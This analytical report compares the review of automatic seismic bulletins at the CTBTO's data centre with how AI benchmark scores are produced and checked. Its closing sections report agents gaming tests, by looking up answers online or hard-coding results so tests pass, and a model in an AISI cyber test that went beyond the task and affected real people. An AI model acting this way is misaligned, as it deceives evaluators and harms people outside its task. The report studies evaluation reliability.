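The two-day limit also leaves analysts less than two days to finish the bulletin once SEL3 covers the day's last events. If the two days start at the event, an earthquake just after midnight on Monday morning needs a reviewed bulletin by the end of Tuesday. SEL3 will not cover Monday's last events until about six o'clock on Tuesday morning. Analysts can review most of Monday's events before then, but they have only 18 hours to review the last ones and check the whole day. If the two days start at the end of Monday, analysts have 42 hours for this work.

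They would also miss some late data. The centre's new software must accept recordings that arrive ten days late, which suits the present target. On a two-day schedule, recordings that arrived on the third day would be too late for the bulletin. This matters because the communications network was available only 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%, largely because of power cuts and maintenance at stations.

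The September 2024 comparison with a baseline bulletin is the closest thing to a public trial of the review. Saragiotis and colleagues report how well the bulletins agreed but not how long the analysts took. That time can't be inferred from the dates either, because the REBs covered 15 to 17 September, and on a ten-day schedule the last of them would have been due on 27 September, the day the experiment ended.

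The IDC has not yet had its formal acceptance test. In 1997, the member states' technical committee planned seven phases for bringing the IDC into service, and the sixth was a full acceptance test. Based on the durations in CTBTO's record of that plan, the test would have ended by early 2000, but CTBTO was still drafting the test plan in 2025. Presumably there has been little urgency because the treaty is not in force.

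### More events for nearly the same number of analysts

From June 1999 to May 2023, the automatic software produced 1.27 million SEL3 events (an average of about 145 a day). Analysts put 945,000 events in the LEB (about 108 a day) and 760,000 in the REB (about 87 a day). Qorbani and colleagues show that the workload grew over the period, while the number of analysts rose only slightly.

One reason is that the network has more stations. A new station adds arrivals to events that analysts would have reviewed anyway and makes more small events detectable. Infrasound, which the IDC added to its routine bulletins in 2010, appears in 53,500 LEB events, or about 11 a day. Qorbani and colleagues say infrasound takes up a notable amount of analysts' time.

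Better software has also added to the analysts' work, because NET-VISA finds events that Global Association misses and an analyst has to check each one. If the IDC uses better software to make the bulletin more complete, it may not save any time.

Qorbani and colleagues estimate that the team lacks the capacity for at least 20% of its workload. They attribute the gap to growth in the work and do not mention the pandemic. Associate analysts can cover 55% of the workload and lead analysts 25%, and the rest often requires two external helpers. If two helpers cover a fifth of the work at the same pace as the regular staff, the regular team is equivalent to only about eight full-time analysts. Losing one analyst to a long illness would then remove about a tenth of the centre's review capacity.

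Without the helpers, the team would finish only four days of data every five days, falling one more day behind each time. A five-day delay would therefore reach the ten-day limit in 25 days.

Planners in 1997 wanted 85 staff at the centre during the last testing phases and 123 in full operation. Monitoring operations, which includes analysts, quality-assurance staff and the people who run the processing, would have 37 of them during testing and 52 in full operation. At the end of 2025, the IDC division had 103 staff on fixed-term contracts, 20 fewer than planned for full operation, although its duties may have changed since 1997.

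The same plan assumed that the IDC would recruit its remaining staff about three months before entry into force, but that training an analyst would take about six months. New analysts would therefore still be training during the first three months of the two-day deadline. Since the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last required ratification, the IDC would have to hire on the day of that ratification to have everyone ready in time. It could shorten the training by recruiting people who had already trained at the IDC or worked at a national data centre.

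### What a great earthquake does to the queue

Two peaks stand out in Qorbani and colleagues' yearly totals, one from the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 and one from the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011. Their monthly charts leave out the Tohoku peak because it would make the other months hard to read.

The REB had 1,078 events in 27.5 hours of the Tohoku data that the IDC replayed, as many as it normally has in about 12 days. A team that could just keep up with ordinary days would have fallen 11 days behind in that time, which is past the ten-day target. With 10% spare capacity, it would need about 110 days to catch up, even if the aftershocks stopped at once. Aftershocks continue for months, though, and they take longer to review because their waves overlap.

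Extra analysts can help after a great earthquake only if they already know the work, because there is no time to train them. NET-VISA should also help more after a great earthquake than on ordinary days. On the Tohoku data, it produced far fewer unmatched events for analysts to check than Global Association did. Analysts would still have had to build about 215 events that NET-VISA missed, compared with about 330 for Global Association. Cross-correlation could find many of the events it missed.

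The IDC could also leave the smallest aftershocks out of the bulletin until it had caught up. That would save the most time, but the bulletin would be least complete just when a state might try to hide a test among the aftershocks.

New software may speed up the review. Experts from 25 national data centres tried out a new interface for analysts until July 2025, and CTBTO expected its wider software project to reach major milestones in 2026. The decision to start the review from NET-VISA's list could also save time if analysts spend less time searching for missing events.

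### Late payments and a frozen budget

Hiring more analysts has become harder. By the end of 2025, member states had paid about 84% of that year's contributions. A year earlier, they had paid about 95% of the contributions due in dollars and 93% of those due in euros. Only 104 states had paid in full by the end of 2025. The member states then kept the 2026 budget at the 2025 level of $139.3 million, with no adjustment for inflation.

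They did let the organisation keep $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, but $9.9 million of it was for maintaining the stations and $2.3 million for training and equipping member states. Neither amount pays for analysts in Vienna to review events, and more reliable stations will send those analysts more data.

None of this proves that late payments have delayed the REB. The secretariat as a whole grew from 312 to 325 fixed-term staff during 2025, and its vacancy rate fell below 5%. With so few vacancies, the IDC can't add many analysts just by recruiting faster. It would need to create posts or move staff from other work.

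### Reviewing one day out of turn

When SEL1 contains a suspicious event, IDC analysts can put the older data aside and review that day's data first, which is quicker than clearing the whole backlog.

Suppose the analysts review one day of data each day and normally issue each bulletin five days after the day it covers. Something suspicious happens on the 10th of the month, when the data for the 6th to the 9th are still waiting. If the analysts review the 10th next, its bulletin comes out on the 11th instead of the 15th, and the four waiting bulletins each come out a day later. Bulletins for the 11th onwards are unaffected.

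The trade-off is worse if the suspicious day is busy. If the 10th contains three days' worth of work, expediting it still brings its bulletin forward by four days, from the 17th to the 13th, but delays each of the other four bulletins by three days. Expediting therefore causes the most delay after a large earthquake, when the queue is already long. A team running nine days behind would push eight other bulletins to the ten-day limit by expediting a single ordinary day.

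Reviewing only the suspicious event would take much less work than reviewing a full day's SEL3, which lists about 145 events on average. The treaty already allows a state to ask for expert analysis of a particular event. But an analyst who looks at one event alone may not notice that some of its arrivals belong to another event, so the review has to include at least the events around it.

Either way, someone must first notice that the day deserves attention. By Kitov's estimate, about 40% of REB events do not start from an event in SEL3. If one of them were a nuclear test, analysts would have no obvious reason to review its day early, and they might not find the test until they reached that day in the normal order.

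## How much accuracy the extra time buys

Graham and Le Bras report that from 2000 to 2020, analysts kept about 50% of SEL3 events out of the REB. Events that were missing from SEL3 and added by analysts made up 17% of the REB.

*Precision* is the share of a list's entries that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real events that the list contains. SEL3 has a precision of about 50% and a recall of about 83% when judged against the REB.

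Qorbani and colleagues count 1,270,000 SEL3 events and 760,000 REB events from June 1999 to May 2023. If both percentages are right, half of the SEL3 total should roughly equal 83% of the REB total, since each is the number of events the two bulletins share. The results are 635,000 and 631,000, so the percentages are consistent, though this doesn't show that the analysts were right. On an average day, SEL3 has about 145 events. Analysts keep about 72 of them for the REB and add about 15 more.

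### What counts as a false event

The 50% overstates how many SEL3 events are false, because some were real but too weakly recorded for the REB. Of every 100 SEL3 events, 50 enter the REB, 7 enter only the LEB, and analysts reject the other 43 from both. Some of those 43 also come from real earthquakes, which the software had split in two.

Judged against the LEB, SEL3 has a precision of 57% and a recall of 80%. Recall varies more between studies than precision does, partly because the studies match events differently. Kebede and Koch (2007), in *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*, matched events by identification number, which an event keeps however much analysts change it. Wang and colleagues tried both identification numbers and a matching program on the same bulletins. The IDC's 2012 trial of NET-VISA, reported by Arora and colleagues, matched events by place, time and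 shared arrivals.

| SEL3 judged against | How events were matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| REB, 2000–2020 | Not stated | 50% | 83% |
| LEB, 2000–2020 | Not stated | 57% | 80% |
| LEB, 2005 | Identification number | 56% | 87% |
| LEB, 2010–2022 | Identification number | Not given | 73% |
| LEB, 2010–2022 | Matching program | Not given | 64% |
| REB, three months of 2012 | Place, time and shared arrivals | 48% | 75% |

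Kitov's estimate that 60% of REB events start from SEL3 is lower than any of these. It may cover more recent years or use a stricter rule for matching events.

Recall by identification number fell from 87% in 2005 to 73% in 2010–2022, but this doesn't mean the software got worse. The IDC added infrasound to its routine bulletins in 2010 and gave analysts NET-VISA's suggestions in 2018, so analysts now find more events that SEL3 lacks.

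### SEL1 against SEL3

Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, compared 587,407 SEL1 events from October 2013 to November 2023 with the LEB. They counted an SEL1 event as valid if an LEB event lay within 5 degrees and 60 seconds of it and shared arrivals with it from at least two stations. By this definition, only 41.6% of the SEL1 events were valid.

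SEL3's precision of 56% or 57% is not directly comparable with SEL1's, because it counts events that kept their identification numbers even though analysts moved them a long way. In Kebede and Koch's data, about 11% of the matched events moved by 5 degrees or more. Excluding them lowers SEL3's precision for 2005 from 56% to about 50%. The five hours between SEL1 and SEL3 therefore seem to raise precision only from about 42% to about 50%, though the two figures come from different years. None of these studies scores SEL2.

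The analysts' review improves precision far more. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), which tests a successor to NET-VISA against a separate reference catalogue, reports 51% precision for SEL3 and nearly perfect precision for the LEB.

Better software could provide some of this improvement without extra waiting. Cohen and colleagues trained programs to predict which SEL1 events analysts would reject, then tested them on a later year of data. Their poster, *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, gives the first two columns below. The third follows from SEL1's starting precision of 41.6%.

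| Real events wrongly flagged | False events caught | Precision of the events left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 59% | 63% |
| 5% | 72% | 71% |
| 10% | 82% | 78% |

At the 5% setting, the events left in SEL1 after one hour would be more reliable than those in SEL3 after six. But the setting would also delete one real event in 20, and a nuclear test could be among them. Publishing each event's score next to it would be safer than deleting the low-scoring events. Analysts could use the scores too, because many of the real events with low scores contained mistakes that analysts later corrected.

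Most of the improvement comes from taking into account the stations that recorded nothing. In the 2026 paper, a version of the program that used only an event's depth, magnitude and station counts caught 30% of false events at the 5% setting. Adding how well the arrival times and wave sizes fitted the event raised this to 35%. When Cohen and colleagues also added each station's chance of detecting the event, the program caught 59%.

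### Errors by magnitude and number of stations

An average precision of 50% is of little use for judging a particular event. Arora and colleagues' seven-day test from March 2009 shows how much SEL3's performance varies. The *azimuthal gap* in the table is the widest angle around an event that contains no detecting station, so a gap above 180 degrees means all the detecting stations lie to one side of the event.

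| LEB events | Number | Found in SEL3 | Average location error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 2 to 3 | 36 | 50.0% | 186 km |
| Magnitude 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% | 104 km |
| Magnitude above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 70 km |
| Gap below 90 degrees | 55 | 100.0% | 22 km |
| Gap of 90 to 180 degrees | 260 | 93.5% | 66 km |
| Gap of 180 to 270 degrees | 273 | 59.7% | 120 km |
| Gap above 270 degrees | 244 | 48.8% | 173 km |

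Station position mattered at least as much as event size. SEL3 contained nearly all the events with stations on several sides, but only about half of those with the widest gaps between stations.

The number of stations is the best quick guide to whether an automatic event is real. NORSAR calls it the most important single criterion and concentrated its checks on events with six or fewer stations. Israelsson's *Comparison of PIDC and IDC Event Bulletins* provides some support. From March to July 2000, the IDC and the prototype centre in Virginia ran nominally the same software on the same data. At least 90% of the automatic events that one centre based on more than five arrivals were also listed by the other. Most events that only one centre listed were based on three or fewer arrivals. However, two copies of the same program can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove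 that an event is real.

The events that SEL3 misses are mostly small. According to Wang and colleagues, analysts added about 36 of them a day to the LEB from 2010 to 2022, typically around magnitude 3.5. Half had fewer than four stations, and 90% had fewer than eight. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, by Ali and Alamneh, also reports that most events analysts find by scanning are below magnitude 4.

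Large aftershock sequences make SEL3 somewhat less complete. Kitov (2026), in *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise*, counted REB events after the great Kamchatka earthquake of 29 July 2025. SEL3 supplied the starting point for 71% of the events in the first six hours of 30 July (196 of 278) and 75% over the whole day (603 of 801). The share was also 75% during six hours of the Tohoku aftershocks in 2011.

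### Changes in location, depth and magnitude

In 2005, analyst review moved 48% of the matched events by less than half a degree (about 55 kilometres) and 63% by less than one degree. Kebede and Koch found a few shifts of more than 100 degrees, over a quarter of the way around the Earth. In such cases the analyst has in effect built a new event and kept the old event number. A few events moved by 20 degrees or more even though SEL3 and the LEB used the same four arrivals, so a location based on four arrivals can be very unstable.

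Fewer than 40% of SEL3 events had error ellipses of 5,000 square kilometres or less, compared with more than 65% of LEB events. About 12% of the ellipses grew during the review. A larger ellipse may still be an improvement. When analysts remove a false arrival, the ellipse grows because there is less data, but it is more likely to contain the event.

Some locations are still very poor after analysts have reviewed them, so a government can't assume that a reviewed location is good. According to *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026), more than 35,000 of about 800,000 REB events have ellipses that extend over 500 kilometres from the centre, and about 4,000 of those extend over 2,000 kilometres.

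There is less evidence on depth. P waves bound for distant stations leave an event steeply, so an event 8 kilometres deeper and one second later would produce almost the same arrival times. Without an echo such as pP, neither the software nor an analyst can easily tell the two apart. By rule, the IDC places events with very uncertain depths at the surface, and Kitov notes that this can shift the calculated location by up to 10 degrees.

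Magnitudes can also change noticeably in individual cases. Review lowered the magnitude of the March 2009 event north of New Zealand from 3.8 in SEL3 to 3.5, which halves the estimated size of the waves. The Chilean earthquake that dropped out after SEL1 had a magnitude of 3.8 in that bulletin and 4.4 in the REB, but the two figures use different magnitude scales.

Review doesn't make magnitudes exact either. Israelsson compared events that both centres had placed within 10 kilometres of each other. The reviewed magnitudes agreed to within 0.1 for only 55% of these events, mostly because the centres had used different numbers of stations. The automatic magnitudes agreed for about 85%, so analysts' choices can make two bulletins less alike.

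### The North Korean test of 9 October 2006

North Korea's first nuclear test took place at 01:35 UTC on 9 October 2006. Within two hours, SEL1 listed an event there with signals from more than ten primary seismic stations. Pearce, in *North Korea*, puts the area of the event's error ellipse at close to 2,500 square kilometres, equal to a circle with a radius of 28 kilometres.

Governments were very interested in the event, so the secretariat sped up that day's REB and issued it late on 11 October. Analysts had confirmed the event and its approximate place and time. Data from one more primary station and several auxiliary stations, together with the analysts' corrections, shrank the ellipse to less than 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area an inspection may cover.

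The REB came out almost three days after the explosion, but Pearce, who headed the IDC's monitoring and analysis section, wrote that it met the schedule planned for after the treaty enters into force. The two-day limit therefore seems to be counted from the end of the day the bulletin covers, not from the event.

It is unclear how much the analysts contributed to the smaller ellipse, because Pearce gives no ellipses for SEL2 and SEL3. The software had auxiliary data for both lists, so it may have achieved part of the reduction within hours.

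The REB also didn't single out the test. Two hours later, the screening software marked the events that looked natural or non-nuclear. It left ten of the day's more than 100 events unmarked, including the North Korean one.

The 2006 test was much better recorded than most events analysts judge. Israelsson found that most automatic events were based on three arrivals. The test's magnitude in the REB was 4.1, just above the 3.9 at which Graham and Le Bras estimate the bulletin becomes complete. North Korea also announced the test. At magnitude 3.1, the waves would have been a tenth as large, and SEL1 might have had only two or three stations, or no event at all. Governments may need the extra days to learn whether a weak event happened at all, while in 2006 those days improved the location of an event that was clearly real.

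### When to act on a provisional event

A government that sees a suspicious event in SEL1 has to decide whether to act now or wait for the review. Let *p* be the chance that the event is real, *B* the benefit of acting now if it is, compared with acting after the review, and *C* the cost of acting if it is false. Acting early is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

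In an invented example, a weak event has a 40% chance of being real, close to the SEL1 average, and a strong one has a 99% chance. The government could ask its own seismologist to check the recordings, or it could announce publicly that something has happened at a test site. Either action is worth 10 units if the event is real. If it isn't, the check loses 1 unit and the announcement loses 40.

| Action | Chance needed | Weak event (40%) | Strong event (99%) |
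|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an expert to check | 1/11, or 9% | 4.0 against 0.6: act | 9.9 against 0.01: act |
| Announce it publicly | 40/50, or 80% | 4.0 against 24: wait | 9.9 against 0.4: act |

Actions that take few resources are therefore worthwhile even when the event is more likely false than real. Cohen and colleagues' scores could identify the exceptions, which are events too unlikely to be real to justify even these actions. At the 5% setting, only about one in 20 of the SEL1 events that their program flags is real, below the 9% needed even for an expert check.

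A government that watches one test site should also get few false alarms. Analysts reject about 62 SEL3 events a day from the LEB, or some 23,000 a year. If these were spread evenly over the globe, only one or two a year would fall within 100 kilometres of a given site. Some sites will have more because the events are not spread evenly, but a seismologist could probably still check them all.

The values of *B* and *C* change with circumstances. The government gains less by acting early when the REB is due in two days than when it is due in ten. A false alarm also does less harm if the announcement makes clear that the result is provisional.

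The chance *p* has to be the chance that what the action assumes is true. A government that wants to accuse another of a nuclear test needs the chance that the event was a nuclear explosion, not just that it was real. A better event list does little to settle whether an event was nuclear. The REB for 9 October 2006 listed more than 100 real events, and only one was a nuclear test.

### How reliable the reviewed bulletin is as a yardstick

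All these precision and recall figures rest on the assumption that the analysts' bulletin is correct. Analysts start from SEL3, so they may miss the same events that SEL3 misses. Such events don't count against SEL3 because they are absent from both lists.

Analysts miss some real events. The US catalogue that Arora and colleagues used has 13 earthquakes with local magnitudes from 3 to 4.5. The LEB included one of them, and NET-VISA found seven. In and around Kazakhstan, the LEB included 17% of the events in a regional catalogue, and NET-VISA found 29%. NET-VISA used only the arrivals that the IDC's own software had detected, so the analysts had access to the same evidence.

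*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* shows how much recall depends on the reference list. Against the paper's fuller catalogue, SEL3's recall was only 6.4%, and the LEB's was only 9%. SEL3's precision was 51%, about the same as against the REB. So the claim that roughly half of SEL3's events are false is fairly secure, but the 83% recall applies only to events that analysts also found.

Researchers at Sandia wondered whether analysts miss events because they have too little time. In *Global and Local Scale High-Resolution Seismic Event Catalogs*, Linville, Brogan and colleagues tested PEDAL, Sandia's own association program, against Global Association. PEDAL missed about 100 fewer events and produced about 30 fewer false ones, judged by the LEB. Many of the PEDAL events counted as false turned out to be real, so an expert analyst reviewed the same two weeks of May 2010 again without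 a deadline.

The expert eventually stopped requiring a minimum number of stations and included every event that seemed real and could be located. The new catalogue had 11,378 events, compared with 1,494 in the LEB. Measured against it, PEDAL missed about 250 fewer events than Global Association and produced about 350 fewer false ones, although neither program's output had changed.

Many of the additional events were detected at too few stations to qualify for the LEB, let alone the REB, so they don't show that the IDC overlooks seven in eight of the events it should list. Brogan's separate review of one day in 2019 found very few events missing from the REB.

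Analysts also disagree about events that are in their starting list. Israelsson compared reviewed bulletins from the two centres for 35 days in 2000 and found that about 80% of the events matched. About a quarter of the unmatched events came from SEL3 events that only one centre had, which suggests that the starting list influences the result. Another quarter were events that analysts had added. For the remaining half, both centres had some version of the event in SEL3, but only one kept it in its reviewed bulletin.

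The comparison probably exaggerates how much two full teams would disagree. The prototype centre had about four analysts and no second review, while the IDC had 12 and a lead analyst who checked their work.

By a rough calculation, such errors could change the main figures by several percentage points. If analysts missed 10% of the events that belong in the REB, and SEL3 missed all of those too, SEL3's true recall would be 75% instead of 83%. If 10% of the SEL3 events left out of the REB actually belonged there, SEL3's precision would be 55% instead of 50%.

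The LEB will change again as a standard of comparison when analysts start from NET-VISA's list. Adding NET-VISA's suggestions to the review has already increased the number of LEB events by about 4.6%, according to Ali and colleagues. Once analysts start from its list, they will be more likely to overlook events that only Global Association finds. Comparisons of the two programs will then tend to favour NET-VISA, just as earlier ones favoured Global Association.

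## How AI test results are produced today, and what human review changes

An AI model's test score, like SEL3, can be ready within hours, and both take days or weeks to check properly. The IDC waits for late recordings and its analysts' review, while AI testers need time to read what the model did, look for faults in the test, and try setups that suit the model better.

### From a task to a score

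SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 tasks. Each comes from a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source Python project later resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.

The automatic grader then runs two sets of tests on the patched code, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and a patch counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

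Models usually do these tasks as *agents*. A program called a *scaffold* gives the model instructions and tools, such as a command line. The scaffold then carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result. The transcript records all of this, so a person or another model can later read how the model reached its answer.

The score is the share of tasks solved. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% range around the score is roughly

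*p* ± 1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ].

A model that solves 300 of 500 tasks scores 60%, give or take 4.3 percentage points. That range accounts for chance in which tasks the test includes, but not for correct answers that the grader marks wrong.

A model's results also vary between attempts, so testers repeat the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

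AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This apparent doubling is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The better evidence is that the newer version also solved a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no model had solved before.

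For a dangerous ability, the chance of at least one success in several attempts may matter more than the success rate of a single attempt, because an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

### Elicitation

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It includes choosing the wording of the instructions, the scaffold and its tools, and how much computing the model may use. A low score soon after a model's release may only mean that nobody has yet found a setup that suits the model.

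Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, measured how much the setup affects models' scores. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. On a benchmark where models try to reproduce the results of research papers, a scaffold built for that purpose beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12. On a web-browsing test, Anthropic's models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with another, so a tester who tried only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which developer's models were better.

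Instructions can also make a model underperform. One benchmark included an instruction not to guess, and some models then withheld answers they had found. Letting a model reason for longer is not a reliable remedy, since it did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Safeguards also make ability harder to measure, because a model that refuses to help with hacking will score badly on a hacking test even if it has the skills. AISI therefore tests some models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which measures what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

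An early success is more informative than an early failure. A model that solves the task without cheating can do it, at least under those conditions, but after a failure the testers may have to try several more setups before they can conclude much.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Elicitation mostly makes early scores too low. Human review of the same work has often shown that scores were too high.

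METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a first small comparison of test results and human review in 2025. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the model's patches passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

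Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the finding that none were usable is weaker evidence than it seems. The true share of passing patches that were usable could have been as high as 60%. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so even these patches had saved much of the work.

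In 2026 METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale, this time with the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written them. The automatic grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR (2026) therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, to avoid penalising the models for the reviewers' inconsistency. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

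| How the patches were judged | Average score, five models |
|---|---|
| Automatic grader | about 58% |
| Maintainers, adjusted for the human baseline | about 33% |
| Maintainers, unadjusted | about 23% |

METR reports a gap between these scores of 24.2 points with the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points without it. Both gaps are far too large to be chance. The averages in the table are derived from these two gaps.

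Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Untidiness may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a model can find and fix a fault, and the automatic score is closer to the truth for that purpose. The maintainers' score is a better measure of how much work the model would save.

The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and the gap may well be different for the models of late 2026. METR found only weak signs that the gap was widening over time, and these nearly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

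### Tests that reject correct patches

An automatic grader can also reject good answers. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it already knew that many tests in the original SWE-bench did this. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed.

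In February 2026 OpenAI published a new audit. It had run its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each one, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task never mentions | 49 | 35.5% |
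| Tests check for extra functions that the task never asked for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mention. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails. In another task, the developers fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three although the instructions describe only one.

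The count of 82 is a minimum because OpenAI examined only the tasks that were hard for o3. Even so, it is 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But models did solve some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the answers in training. In one case, its written reasoning included an option that the tests required but the instructions did not, which the model recalled from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some tasks or their solutions from memory.

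OpenAI's audit and METR's study measure different things, although their results seem to contradict each other. The audit is the better guide to whether the tests are fair. Maintainers in METR's study looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the grader had rejected a valid patch. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%. Maintainers would also reject a patch that failed an unfair test if it had real faults, so their reviews can miss unfair tests.

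OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Less than 20% of the tasks remained unsolved, so models must have passed many of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lenient that they accept incomplete solutions.

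A faulty test affects every model that takes it, and correcting it can change scores that developers published years earlier. Reading one model's answers more carefully would not reveal most of these faults. OpenAI found them by comparing many attempts at the same task, much as the IDC compared thousands of events and found that its software kept mislabelling waves at one Bolivian station.

### What a score leaves out

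Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for specific kinds of behaviour. On one benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the answers online instead of working them out. In other transcripts, agents had written plausible-looking results directly into their programs so that the tests would pass. In 2025, METR excluded several of its own runs because the agent had found the original developer's solution on the web.

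Other failures came from the test environment rather than the model. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, but if a model fails half of its tasks, such obstacles could lower its score by up to 20 percentage points.

The search also uncovered an error in the researchers' own test. A scaffold supplied with a customer-service benchmark contained some of the benchmark's questions as worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs when they found this, and they dropped that scaffold from their analysis.

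Some of what they found would not change a score, however good the grader. An agent that gives up on a booking and one that leaks the customer's card details both get zero. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 are a more serious example. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A list of which runs retrieved the data would not have shown this.

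### The setup error in AISI's hardest cyber range

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range* (a simulated network for testing attacks). AISI had spent five months building it and had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit a route into a well-designed company network by themselves.

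Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is 74% to 100%.

But AISI also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than intended. The range of 74% to 100% describes how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed from that easier starting point. It doesn't account for the setup error, just as an error ellipse doesn't account for an arrival that came from a different earthquake. More runs with the same setup would narrow the range but wouldn't correct the error.

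The result is still valuable. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before, and extra access alone would not explain that. If Sol had the same access, the comparison between the models is also still valid. It remains uncertain how often the new models would succeed from the intended starting point. AISI could find out by repeating the runs from there. At the median cost of $168 each, another 12 would cost about $2,000 in model usage.

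Anyone who quotes the score should also mention that the models' safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin's headline gives the fastest run's time, five hours, but the median was 15.4 hours.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the scores, together with these conditions, 18 days after testing ended. A score released on 14 November might have been just as accurate, but if nobody had yet noticed the setup error, readers would have assumed that the test began from the intended starting point.

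### The time it takes to read transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, and their software cut the time for a full evaluation from weeks to hours. The runs produced 2.5 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words) of exchanges with the models, an average of 115,000 per run. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly six hours to read an average run and more than 60 working years to read them all. Reading would actually take less time, because a scaffold usually resends the earlier part of the run to the model at each step and a reader could skip the repeats, but people could still read only a small sample of the runs.

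Checking the tasks is also slow. The original selection of SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews, three for each task, and still let through at least 82 flawed tasks. The February 2026 audit took at least 828 more reviews. For SWE-Bench Pro, software first picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. If each of those 1,430 reviews took an hour, one engineer would need about 36 working weeks to do them all.

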